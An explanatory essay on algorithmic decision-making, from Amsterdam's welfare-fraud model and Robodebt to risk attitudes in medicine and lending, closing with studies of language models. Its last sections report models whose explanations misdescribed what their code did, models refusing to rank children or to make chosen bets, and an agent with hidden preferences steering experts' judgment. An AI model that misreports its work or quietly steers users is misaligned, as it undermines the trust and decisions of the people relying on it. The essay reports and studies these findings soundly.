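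Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that both groups would face needless investigations at the same rate.

The drawback of that choice is that equalising the wrongly flagged share of each group would not equalise the risk to honest applicants. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the others. If the city had brought the wrongly flagged share down to 13.7% in both groups, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrongful flag (13.7 out of 40.3), compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. If caseworkers had too readily labelled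 non-Dutch applicants as needing investigation in the past, the data would also understate the problem, since some apparently correct flags would be errors.

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A common version of the method gives each case a weight of

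expected number if nationality and label were unrelated ÷ actual number

Half of all cases are labelled investigation-worthy, so the expected number in each category is 50. The 40 Western cases with the label get a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and the 60 non-Western ones get 50/60, or 0.83. The weights are reversed for cases without the label. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to use other facts as clues to nationality.

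After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew. So did the difference between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. An auditor can test any one of these combinations, but as more characteristics are combined, the groups soon become too small to measure.

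### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations instead of fewer, and that the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant investigation than those caseworkers had picked. The bias also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens.

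The model was trained on data in which most cases deserved investigation, then used to score a population in which few did, so its threshold was probably too low. This plausibly explains the excess of flags, and the city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has as good an explanation for the reversed bias, some of which may have been chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference of 2.2 percentage points would be within the margin of error of about 3 points.

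The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center says caseworkers assessed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening, which would have left the city without a direct comparison. On the errors, Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because Lighthouse analysed counts for each group, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier data. In either account, the city had not met its own condition for continuing, which was to show that the model was free of discrimination.

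Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. A larger pilot might have settled the question of bias, and a higher threshold might have reduced the number of investigations, so the result did not rule out a workable model. Ending the pilot also returned screening to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

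The city spent about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought it might have been better to hire people to talk to residents. Still, the trial exposed at most about 1,600 applicants to a poor model, fewer than the number of letters Robodebt was sending each day, and staff reviewed the applications it flagged before any decision was made.

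### Who pays for a wrong flag

The Participation Council's objection about proportion depends on the base rate, the share of cases that involve fraud, which matters for any fraud model. The council put this at around 3% of applications. The caseworkers' record is consistent with that figure, since they flagged about 7% of people and fewer than half of the investigations found anything.

Let π be the base rate, s the share of fraudulent applications that a model flags and f the share of honest ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged application is fraudulent is

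πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a model is fairly good, with s at 80% and f at 10%, and scores 10,000 applications.

| Base rate | Fraudulent and flagged | Honest and flagged | Honest people among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 11% |
| 7% | 560 | 930 | 62% |
| 3% | 240 | 970 | 80% |

If a developer tests this model on data where half the cases are fraudulent, one in nine flags will be wrong. When the same model is used in a city where 3% of cases are fraudulent, four in five flags will be wrong. To reduce that to one in two, the model would have to flag only 2.5% of honest applicants while still catching 80% of the fraud.

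Whether four honest people out of five is too many depends on how much of a burden an investigation is and who bears it. Suppose that stopping a wrong payment saves the city €2,000 and each investigation takes €300 of staff time. The city then gains, on average, from investigating any application with more than a 15% chance (300/2,000) of being fraudulent. If 3% of all applications are fraudulent, about 20% of the flagged ones are, so investigating all 1,210 flagged applications saves the city €117,000 after staff costs.

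Now suppose a needless investigation costs an honest applicant €500 in late rent, lost working time and worry. The condition becomes

2,000p > 300 + 500(1 − p)

This requires p to exceed 32%. The same investigations lose €368,000 when the harm to 970 honest applicants is included. A finance department that looks only at its own budget would expand the scheme, because other people bear most of the cost.

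Amsterdam took some account of this harm by considering the effects of needless investigations when it chose its fairness measure. But equalising wrongful flags between groups does not limit their total, so a model that wrongly flagged 30% of every group would pass the fairness test.

Robodebt's accounting was worse, because a false debt that somebody paid counted towards the promised savings and looked like a confirmed case. *Administration by algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020) describes a similar problem in hiring software, where outcomes are recorded only for the people hired, so wrongful rejections stay hidden. An agency that treats silence or payment as proof that it was right will learn little about its false positives, since the people it hurts most may be the least able to dispute a decision.

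### What a right to contest requires

Leah could have appealed, but she would first have had to receive the letter, and the department wrote to former claimants at addresses that could be years old. She would also have had to see how it had worked out the debt, which the notices did not explain. If hers had listed her earnings as A$500 in every fortnight, she would have seen immediately what was wrong. Staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. She would also have needed evidence, which the department had legal powers to demand from her employer but usually left claimants to find.

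The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made recommendations that address many of these obstacles. It called for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how automated decisions work, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can check. It said the agency should not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. It also asked the government to consider the importance of legal aid and community legal centres when deciding their funding. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* reports that the Australian Council of Social Service made similar demands to a parliamentary inquiry and added that people need to know where to get help with an appeal.

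Individual appeals alone can't repair a faulty rule. If one person in 50 appeals and every appeal succeeds, 98% of the wrong decisions stand. The department treated the tribunal's early rulings as isolated cases, so they did not protect other claimants. Nobody published the rulings either, so lawyers elsewhere could not easily use them. The commission therefore recommended publishing important first-instance rulings and alerting senior officials to them. It also proposed a body with power to audit automated systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider the audit body and a new legal framework.

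Contesting a statistical score is harder than contesting a sum. Bannister and Connolly recount research on a school district in Houston that used a private company's system in decisions about teachers' jobs. Nobody in the district could explain the system's results, and the company refused to let experts examine it. Smart Check was far more open, and an applicant could have corrected a wrong address count. But if all the facts were correct and the pattern was still misleading in their case, the applicant could only have asked the city to look at their circumstances.

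A flag is also not a formal decision, so an applicant who gets the full benefit after weeks of delay may have nothing to appeal against. Amsterdam's safeguard was human review. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, says that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. This helps only if the first employee is willing to reject a flag. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that fraud examiners tend to rely too heavily on risk scores, and argues that pilots should study how staff use a score as well as how accurate it is.

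### Legal duties to assess the impact

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Smart Check would probably count. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before first using a system of this kind, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The body must state how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It must also describe who will oversee the system and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

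The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for welfare systems, so they may not yet bind an agency in December 2026. The Act's bans, which cover some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. European data-protection law, which has applied since 2018, requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects.

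The AI Act would probably not apply to Robodebt even if a European government ran it, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Data-protection law does not exclude such software. A legislator who wants to prevent another Robodebt should therefore base legal duties on what a system does to people, whatever technology it uses.

An assessment on paper can also miss faults that appear only in use. Amsterdam completed assessments of privacy, human rights and the risks of AI before its pilot. According to the register entry, the model could choose cases better than staff and treated most groups more equally. The entry still contained these claims in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot.

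## Medical tests and loans: attitude to risk and missing knowledge

The Amsterdam calculation added up average gains and losses, which suits a city that handles thousands of applications. A patient deciding whether to have an operation makes the choice only once. Two patients who agree about the odds may still choose differently, because one would give up more than the other to avoid a small chance of disaster. Risk analysts call this a person's risk attitude.

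### A biopsy that the patient declined

The Stanford engineering professor Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, describes a woman whose mammogram was essentially clear apart from a minor imaging problem. A needle biopsy found no cancer, but the image was still slightly fuzzy, and an AI system recommended a surgical biopsy. The recommendation was based on the image, the patient's age and, apparently, the risk in the general population. The patient knew more about her health and family medical history, and she also cared about the pain of recovery and possible infection. After a second medical opinion, she declined the operation.

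Paté-Cornell separates the facts in such a case from the attitude to risk. The right data can show how often a needle biopsy misses a tumour, but not how much pain a person ought to accept to avoid a small chance of an undetected cancer, because "there is no 'right' risk attitude". A recommendation should therefore reflect the attitude of the person who will live with the result.

Every recommendation made under uncertainty includes an attitude to risk, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Paté-Cornell (Risk Analysis, 2024) traces this attitude to the analysts who write the software, the organisation they serve, the experts who inform them and the way they identify the options. These people may not know who will use the system, or they may copy choices others made in different circumstances. Paté-Cornell wants users to be able to see and adjust the risk attitude.

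Twenty-five years later the patient was free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell writes that the decision "turned out to be the right one". But her good health is weak evidence that she chose well, which depends on what she knew and wanted at the time. If the needle had missed a cancer in 1% of women in her position, 99 out of 100 who declined would have no such cancer, and even if it had missed one in 10%, 90 out of 100 would have none.

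### Measuring risk aversion

Economists describe risk attitudes with a utility function U(x), where x is the amount of something good that a person has, such as health or money, and U is how much they value having it. For a risk-averse person the curve flattens as x rises, so losing a unit hurts more than gaining one helps. The standard measure is

risk aversion = −U″(x)/U′(x)

Here U′ is the slope of the curve and U″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary units of utility. The formula works only if x is what the person has. Paté-Cornell describes x as a potential loss, which would reverse the sign.

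The simplest case is exponential utility, U(x) = −exp(−gx), for which risk aversion equals g at every level of x. Suppose a surgical biopsy costs a patient 1 unit of health for certain, in pain and time. Declining it carries a 1% chance of losing 60 units to a cancer that surgery would have caught. The expected loss from declining is 0.6, so a patient who cared only about averages would decline. For a risk-averse patient, let c be the certain loss that would be exactly as bad as declining. If present health is zero on the scale,

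U(−c) = 0.99 U(0) + 0.01 U(−60)

With exponential utility, this becomes exp(gc) = 0.99 + 0.01 exp(60g), and so

c = (1/g) ln(0.99 + 0.01 exp(60g))

The patient should have the operation if c is more than 1.

| Risk aversion (g) | Certain loss as bad as declining | Choice | Lowest chance of cancer that justifies surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.60 | Decline | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | Decline | 1.2% |
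| 0.05 | 3.5 | Have the biopsy | 0.27% |

All three patients face the same facts, but a patient can also disagree with a computer for reasons other than risk attitude. The patient with g = 0.05 would also decline if her family history put her own chance of cancer at 0.2%, or if she dreaded surgery enough to count it as 4 units instead of 1. The woman in Paté-Cornell's story had reasons of all these kinds, as do clinicians who choose a threshold for sepsis alerts. Changing the risk attitude set in the software would still have left out her family history.

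### When other people share the risk

If only the patient bears the outcome, there is a strong case for using her attitude to risk. Self-driving cars are a harder case. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob that lets passengers set a car's risk aversion, and notes that an accident at a daring setting might raise questions of liability. Pedestrians would also bear part of the risk, but they couldn't adjust the knob. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that AI agents matched to reckless users could threaten others and might leave nobody accountable for the harm. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of the work, which has the same title, developers could also face legal and moral liability. A sensible compromise would let users choose within limits that protect everyone else.

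The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that a designer or regulator who looks at all of a system's decisions together should want the system to be risk-neutral in each one, because this will almost certainly lead to better results overall.

Suppose 10,000 patients face the choice in the example. They would lose 10,000 units of health in total if all of them had the operation, and about 6,000 if none did. If their risks are independent, the second figure would very probably be between 4,800 and 7,200. For a health service, operating on none would therefore greatly reduce the total loss, with little uncertainty. But about 100 patients would lose 60 units each, and the others could not transfer any health to them. A patient with g = 0.05 would still prefer the operation, and the other 9,999 patients do not reduce her risk. Thoma's argument works better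 for an institution that both receives the gains and bears the losses, such as a bank with thousands of borrowers.

Asking people about their attitudes to risk does not settle the matter either. In the abstract for the Global Priorities Institute seminar *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma points out that people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently. This is irrational under standard theory, which does not specify which of the two attitudes they should change.

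### The risk attitudes of language models

Language models now give advice on such choices, and researchers have begun to measure the models' attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens and its newer GPT-5.6 at about 9.5. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the researchers treat 9.5 as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other recent models, and its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it was shown the sure amounts together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

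If a token were worth one unit of health, the patient with g = 0.05 would switch at 7.6 tokens and the patient with g = 0.01 at 9.5. Their answers differ by less than two tokens, yet only one of them would have the operation. Bets at even odds are therefore an imprecise way to predict how a model will handle the risk of a rare disaster, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other odds.

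*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separated how dangerous a model judged a situation to be from what it chose to do. The study compared six models with 100 people in drone navigation, emergency triage and investment. Five of the models ranked in nearly the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with drones but the most cautious in the other two, so a test in one field may not predict behaviour in another. The models also had a narrower range of attitudes than the people. A hospital that used one model for everyone would give some patients unsuitable advice, unless the model adjusted to each patient.

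Language models may adjust their advice less than their wording suggests. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, and added statements of what the patient wanted, such as fewer side effects even at the cost of a shorter life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. The models differed by more than this when no preference was stated, with GPT-5.2 averaging 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaging 2.0. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not make it more responsive. The study was a small pilot in which the models rated their own advice, and it had no benchmark for how far a good doctor's advice would have moved. Its results are still a reason not to treat an acknowledgement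 as evidence that the advice has changed.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) found that telling small open models to be bold or cautious shifted their choices in the intended direction, but only roughly. Further training on examples of the desired choices worked more reliably. Users also have to convey what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about half of the participants conveyed their risk preferences to an AI agent better by making a series of choices, and a quarter did so better by writing instructions. *Position* (2025) argues that overly cautious health advice is itself dangerous, and in the biopsy example caution means surgery, so making every model cautious would not avoid the problem.

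### Refusing borrowers the bank knows little about

Lenders can be risk-averse about their own ignorance. Suppose a bank has lent to 500 long-term residents, of whom 475 repaid, and to 60 recent arrivals, of whom 57 repaid. Both groups have a repayment rate of 95%. The bank approves an applicant only if it is confident that at least 90% of the applicant's group repay. To decide, its software calculates the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate p among n past borrowers:

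p − 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Group | Past borrowers | Repaid | Lower end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 500 | 95% | 0.931 | Approve |
| Recent arrivals | 60 | 95% | 0.895 | Refuse |

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, describe uncertainty bias, which arises when the data contain fewer members of one group and the decision rule penalises uncertainty. In their simulation, each data set had 500 people, all with a 95% chance of repaying, yet the rule refused non-white applicants whenever they made up less than 30% of the population. Deleting race from the data would not reliably help, because there are also few records for unusual combinations of job, address and spending.

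A group with a 95% repayment rate needs 73 past borrowers to qualify under the formula above. That formula is inaccurate for small groups, and a better one, the Wilson interval, raises the number to about 140. The recent arrivals cannot reach either number while the bank refuses them. Refusing a loan, like jailing a defendant, prevents anyone from seeing the outcome that might have shown the decision to be wrong.

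Variation within a group can have a similar effect. Haupt and Narayanan (2024) observe that credit scores often vary widely among members of underrepresented minorities, partly because of past inequities in access to good credit. A lender whose algorithm avoids variable results may therefore avoid lending to these groups.

### Intervals and the answer "I don't know"

Gray attributes uncertainty bias to confusing aleatory uncertainty (some recent arrivals will default and others will not) with epistemic uncertainty (the bank knows the group's repayment rate only roughly). The software reduces both to one number and compares it with 0.90, so a lack of information leads to the same refusal as a bad record.

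Gray proposes that algorithms report intervals. One sleep apnoea questionnaire, for example, can give a patient a risk of 30.9% and the label "low risk". A doctor who saw 29% to 33% instead would know that the estimate was stable, while one who saw 5% to 95% would know not to rely on it. Gray's doctoral thesis, *The Importance of Risk and Uncertainty for Humane Algorithms* (2023), shows how to produce such intervals by keeping every model that could fit uncertain data instead of one "middle-of-the-road" model. Gray, the risk analyst Scott Ferson and colleagues have also released software for calculating with imprecise probabilities.

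A humane algorithm, in Gray's sense, would accept uncertain inputs too. A patient who has been coughing for somewhere between three weeks and two months could enter that range instead of inventing an exact figure. The algorithm would also come with its provenance, a record of where the data came from, who cleaned them and who made which assumptions. At the bank, a loan officer could see from this record that the figure of 0.895 came from only 60 people.

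With intervals, the bank could approve applicants whose whole interval lies above 0.90 and refuse those whose whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes 0.90, the software would return "I don't know" and pass the case to a person. The interval for recent arrivals runs from 0.895 to about 1, so they would get a review instead of a refusal. This would be less unfair, but they would still wait longer, and probably supply more documents, than long-term residents who repay equally well.

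Gray's examples from engineering show both the appeal and the danger of abstention. At the Alton Towers theme park in 2015, operators bypassed a rollercoaster's safety system after many false alarms, and two cars collided. Gray suggests that the operators might have trusted a system that distinguished an unsafe track from one whose safety it could not confirm. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots when its airspeed sensors froze. The pilots, who were not used to flying the aircraft at that height, stalled it, and everyone on board died. Gray thinks that a clear explanation of the faulty readings might have saved them. Abstention is useful only if the person who must take over has the information, time and skill to do so.

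### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian statistician, who treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with data, could answer that the bank never needed the interval. Suppose the bank gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 9 when one defaults. It breaks even at a repayment rate of 90%. Its expected profit on a single loan depends only on its best estimate of the chance of repayment, however uncertain that estimate is. If the bank starts by treating every repayment rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees r repayments among n borrowers, its estimate is

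(r + 1)/(n + 2)

This gives 476/502, or 0.948, for long-term residents and 58/62, or 0.935, for recent arrivals. Both are above 0.90, so the bank should lend to both. On this view, the bank refused loans because it disliked uncertainty. That dislike is much harder to justify in a lender with thousands of loans than in a patient facing surgery.

This is a good answer for one loan or ten. A thousand loans to recent arrivals would be different, because their repayments all depend on the same unknown rate. On the bank's evidence, there is about a 13% chance that the true rate is below 90%. If it is 88%, the bank will lose an average of 0.2 units per loan, and making more loans will not reduce that average.

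When the bank has very few records, the estimate also depends on what the bank assumes at the start. If only three recent arrivals had borrowed and all had repaid, the formula would give 4/5, or 0.80, and the bank would refuse the next one. If the bank instead assumed that newcomers probably resemble earlier borrowers, and gave this assumption the weight of 20 people, 19 of whom had repaid, the estimate would be 22/23, or 0.96, and the bank would lend. Gray's doubts about single probabilities apply most strongly here, because either figure would look like knowledge but would come mainly from an assumption. With 60 borrowers, the two starting assumptions give 0.935 and 0.95, and the bank would lend in both cases. An analyst can try several reasonable starting assumptions and answer "I don't know" only when they lead to different decisions.

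### Whether more information improves decisions

Gray accepts that the best way to express uncertainty is unclear. In one experiment, people did better with less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real applications. Some saw a risk score from an AI model, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, specialists were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

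Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to people being bad at combining a score with their own impressions. A specialist may refuse an applicant whose score is slightly above the cut-off, even though an ideal statistician with the same information would approve. The simple signal groups that applicant with much stronger ones, so the specialist approves.

The experiment did not test intervals, so it is not direct evidence against Gray's proposal. The specialists also had no useful information beyond what the AI model used. They earned the same 10 cents for a correct refusal as for a correct approval, so 50% was a suitable cut-off. A bank that loses 9 units on a default and gains 1 on a repayment would need a cut-off of 90%. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how to weigh those losses, and Paté-Cornell's demand that preferences be visible and adjustable applies to this choice.

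Scores can also change people's attitude to risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about government home-improvement loans or release before trial. They separated participants' estimates of risk from their decisions, so they could distinguish better forecasting from greater caution. Participants who saw a score forecast more accurately. In the loan task, they also became more risk-averse at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the release task, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9%. Professionals handling real cases may behave differently, but if they don't, a government that introduces more accurate risk scores could tighten its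 lending without deciding to.

The value of letting software abstain depends on who decides instead. Suppose a bank's software would be right about 60 of its 100 most doubtful applications. If the bank passes them to loan officers who get 70 right, it gains ten correct decisions. If the officers get 55 right, the bank loses five and has to pay for their time. Human review has had mixed results elsewhere. Allegheny's screeners caught many faulty scores, while most of the judges in the bail research did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

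Unlike a surgeon, a bank can also resolve its doubts by making a limited number of loans. Another 80 loans would give it 140 past borrowers among the recent arrivals, about enough to satisfy the original rule if 95% of them repay. If the true repayment rate is only 88%, the 80 loans would lose about 16 units on average, less than the cost of two defaults.

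## Language models that choose what to predict

People chose the target in each of the earlier cases. The makers of the care-management software chose spending, and Allegheny County's developers chose foster-care placement. Analysts can now describe a problem to a language model and get code for a predictive model. If they do not specify the target exactly, the language model chooses it.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, released in November 2026, Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested how well language models choose what to predict. They focused on decision dependence. An analyst can often correct this problem by changing which records the code uses for training, while correcting a poor proxy, such as medical spending, usually requires different data.

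### The test

The researchers used three settings. In each, the intended target was what would happen to a person without the intervention.

| Setting | Past intervention | Share of people who had it | Outcome in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Investigation and services | 51% | New report within six months |
| Healthcare | Care-management programme | 0.9% | Medical costs |
| Employment | Job training | 9.9% | Later earnings |

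The child-welfare records were artificial and made to resemble Allegheny County's. The healthcare records were an altered version of the artificial data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The employment records came from a real American job-training experiment and a comparison group.

Each request described the problem, explained the columns, showed ten example rows and asked for code. The child-welfare request was for a model of new reports to "inform future screening decisions". Its list of columns mentioned that investigated families had received counselling and home visits, so a careful reader could have worked out that the records understated some children's risk.

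In August 2026 the researchers tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In September they added five newer ones: Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. They wrote seven versions of each request, with different amounts of guidance, and sent every version to every model 30 times. They collected 9,240 responses, including those for a second set of child-welfare data.

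They accepted code that used any of three procedures:

- It trains only on people who did not have the intervention.
- It trains on everyone, with the intervention as an input, and then sets that input to "no" for every prediction.
- It trains on people without the intervention but gives more weight to those whose records made an intervention likely. If the agency left only one in four similar families alone, each of those families counts as four.

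Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in the test, scored the code and the explanations, and nobody ran the code. One of the researchers scored samples by hand to check. The researcher's scores for the code matched the model's in all 250 of the August checks and in 104 of 105 in the main September sample. Their scores for the explanations matched less often. In one small sample, they matched on what a response claimed to predict in only 16 of 21 cases.

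### How much the instructions mattered

The table gives the percentage of responses whose code estimated the intended target, first for the August models and then for the September ones.

| Guidance in the request | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 23 | 0 → 2 | 20 → 78 |
| How staff will use the predictions, and that the intervention may change outcomes | 51 → 100 | 57 → 99 | 51 → 99 |
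| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56 → 99 | 67 → 99 | 79 → 100 |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68 → 100 | 72 → 99 | 78 → 100 |
| The target in mathematical notation, and the assumption of no unrecorded confounding | 93 → 100 | 96 → 100 | 99 → 100 |
| An instruction to train only on people without the intervention | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Notation, assumption and instruction together | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 |

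The products differed widely on child welfare, where the overall rate was 23%. Without guidance, Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 responses, Fable 5.1 in 7 and GPT-6 Sol in 3, while GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 never did.

The healthcare result probably matters least, even though it looks the worst, because fewer than one patient in a hundred had joined the programme. Ignoring the programme's effect would barely change most predictions, although it could matter for the sickest patients if many of them had joined. In the child-welfare data, 30% of children would have had a new report without an investigation and 10% with one. If investigators had visited half the children regardless of risk, a model trained on all the records would estimate the average risk at about 20%, a third lower than the 30% risk without an investigation. Real agencies visit some kinds of family far more than others,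 so the error can also change which children the model ranks as most at risk.

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the training experiment is a standard example in research on cause and effect. But recognising the data is not enough to do well. Among the September models, 26% of healthcare responses named the original study or related work, compared with 1.6% of employment responses. Obermeyer and colleagues' article is famous for its lesson about using spending as a proxy, which does not help a programmer decide how to handle patients who were already getting help.

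The models failed without guidance partly because of how the request was written. It specified the column to predict, so a programmer who predicted that column would have followed the instruction. But the request also included the purpose, and busy analysts are likely to write similar requests.

The near-perfect scores in the second row also need careful interpretation. The request for that row said that screening "may have protective effects" and that the finished model would not know the screening decision. An analyst who can write this has already noticed the problem. Unlike many of the August models, the September models could turn a plain description of the problem into suitable code, but that is little help to an analyst who has never heard of decision dependence.

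### Responses that named the problem and left it in

Many responses described the distortion and then supplied code that ignored it. Without guidance, the September models' 150 responses in each setting divided as follows:

| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code estimated the intended target | 34 | 3 | 117 |
| Code did not, and the text warned that it did not | 63 | 25 | 21 |
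| Code did not, and the text mentioned the problem without that warning | 23 | 35 | 0 |
| Code did not, and the text did not mention the problem | 30 | 87 | 12 |

A child-welfare analyst who read every explanation carefully would therefore have had either suitable code or a plain warning in 97 of 150 cases, while an analyst who only ran the code would have had the right target in 34.

Some responses explained their code misleadingly. In one, an August model trained a predictor on all the children, investigated or not, but wrote that it ranked them by their risk "if a case were not screened in". The August models made such claims more often when the request described the setting (8.1% of responses) than when it gave no guidance (3.8%). The extra detail may have helped models describe the right approach before they could write the code for it. The September models made misleading claims in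 2 of 1,350 responses (0.1%) to the more detailed requests.

When the request simply told the models to train on people without the intervention, nearly all did so, but only 2.4% of suitable August responses and 21% of September ones named any assumption behind the method. One such assumption is that there is no unrecorded confounding. If that assumption is false, as in the example of the sober grandmother, the method gives the wrong answer even when the model follows the instruction perfectly.

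Asking a model to check its own work helped somewhat. In a follow-up with the August models, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence, from 0 to 100%, that its choice of training records avoided the distortion. The models could instead answer that their approach did not try to avoid it. They gave that answer for 306 of 410 responses with unsuitable code, but also for 104 of 830 with suitable code. The answers also depended on the format. In 331 cases, a model that had declined to give a percentage chose a level of confidence when the researchers offered words instead of numbers.

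In 44 August responses, all but one from GPT-5.6 Sol, the models declined to rank individual children, citing concerns about the effect on families. The researchers left these responses out of the scores. None of the September models declined, so an agency cannot rely on a language model to raise the question of whether to build the system.

The study covers only one kind of error. In the healthcare setting, code that predicts what a patient would cost without the programme could get full marks, even though it repeats the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The models also had one attempt each and could not run the code or ask questions. Agents, which are language models that can run programs and revise their work over many steps, might do better or worse.

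### Experts who adopt an agent's preferences

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that AI agents write the code and do the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The underlying study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions.

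Each participant used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advice service for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding the service or ending it. On the way they had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
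- whether to adjust for differences in the level of productivity between farms or compare changes over time
- whether to assess the effect for all member farms or only for those that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the evidence was clearly against that option.

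Choosing a productivity measure means choosing a target, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose the advice raises the harvest from 5.00 to 5.25 tonnes per hectare and operating costs from $1,000 to $1,040. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, but yield per dollar rises by only about 1%. If the board wants a gain of at least 3%, an analyst who measures yield per hectare will recommend expanding the service and one who measures yield per dollar will recommend ending it, though neither has made a mistake.

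Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the productivity measure alone, they chose it 92% of the time. The coin flips for the four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned that comparison. The agent's separate preference about the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

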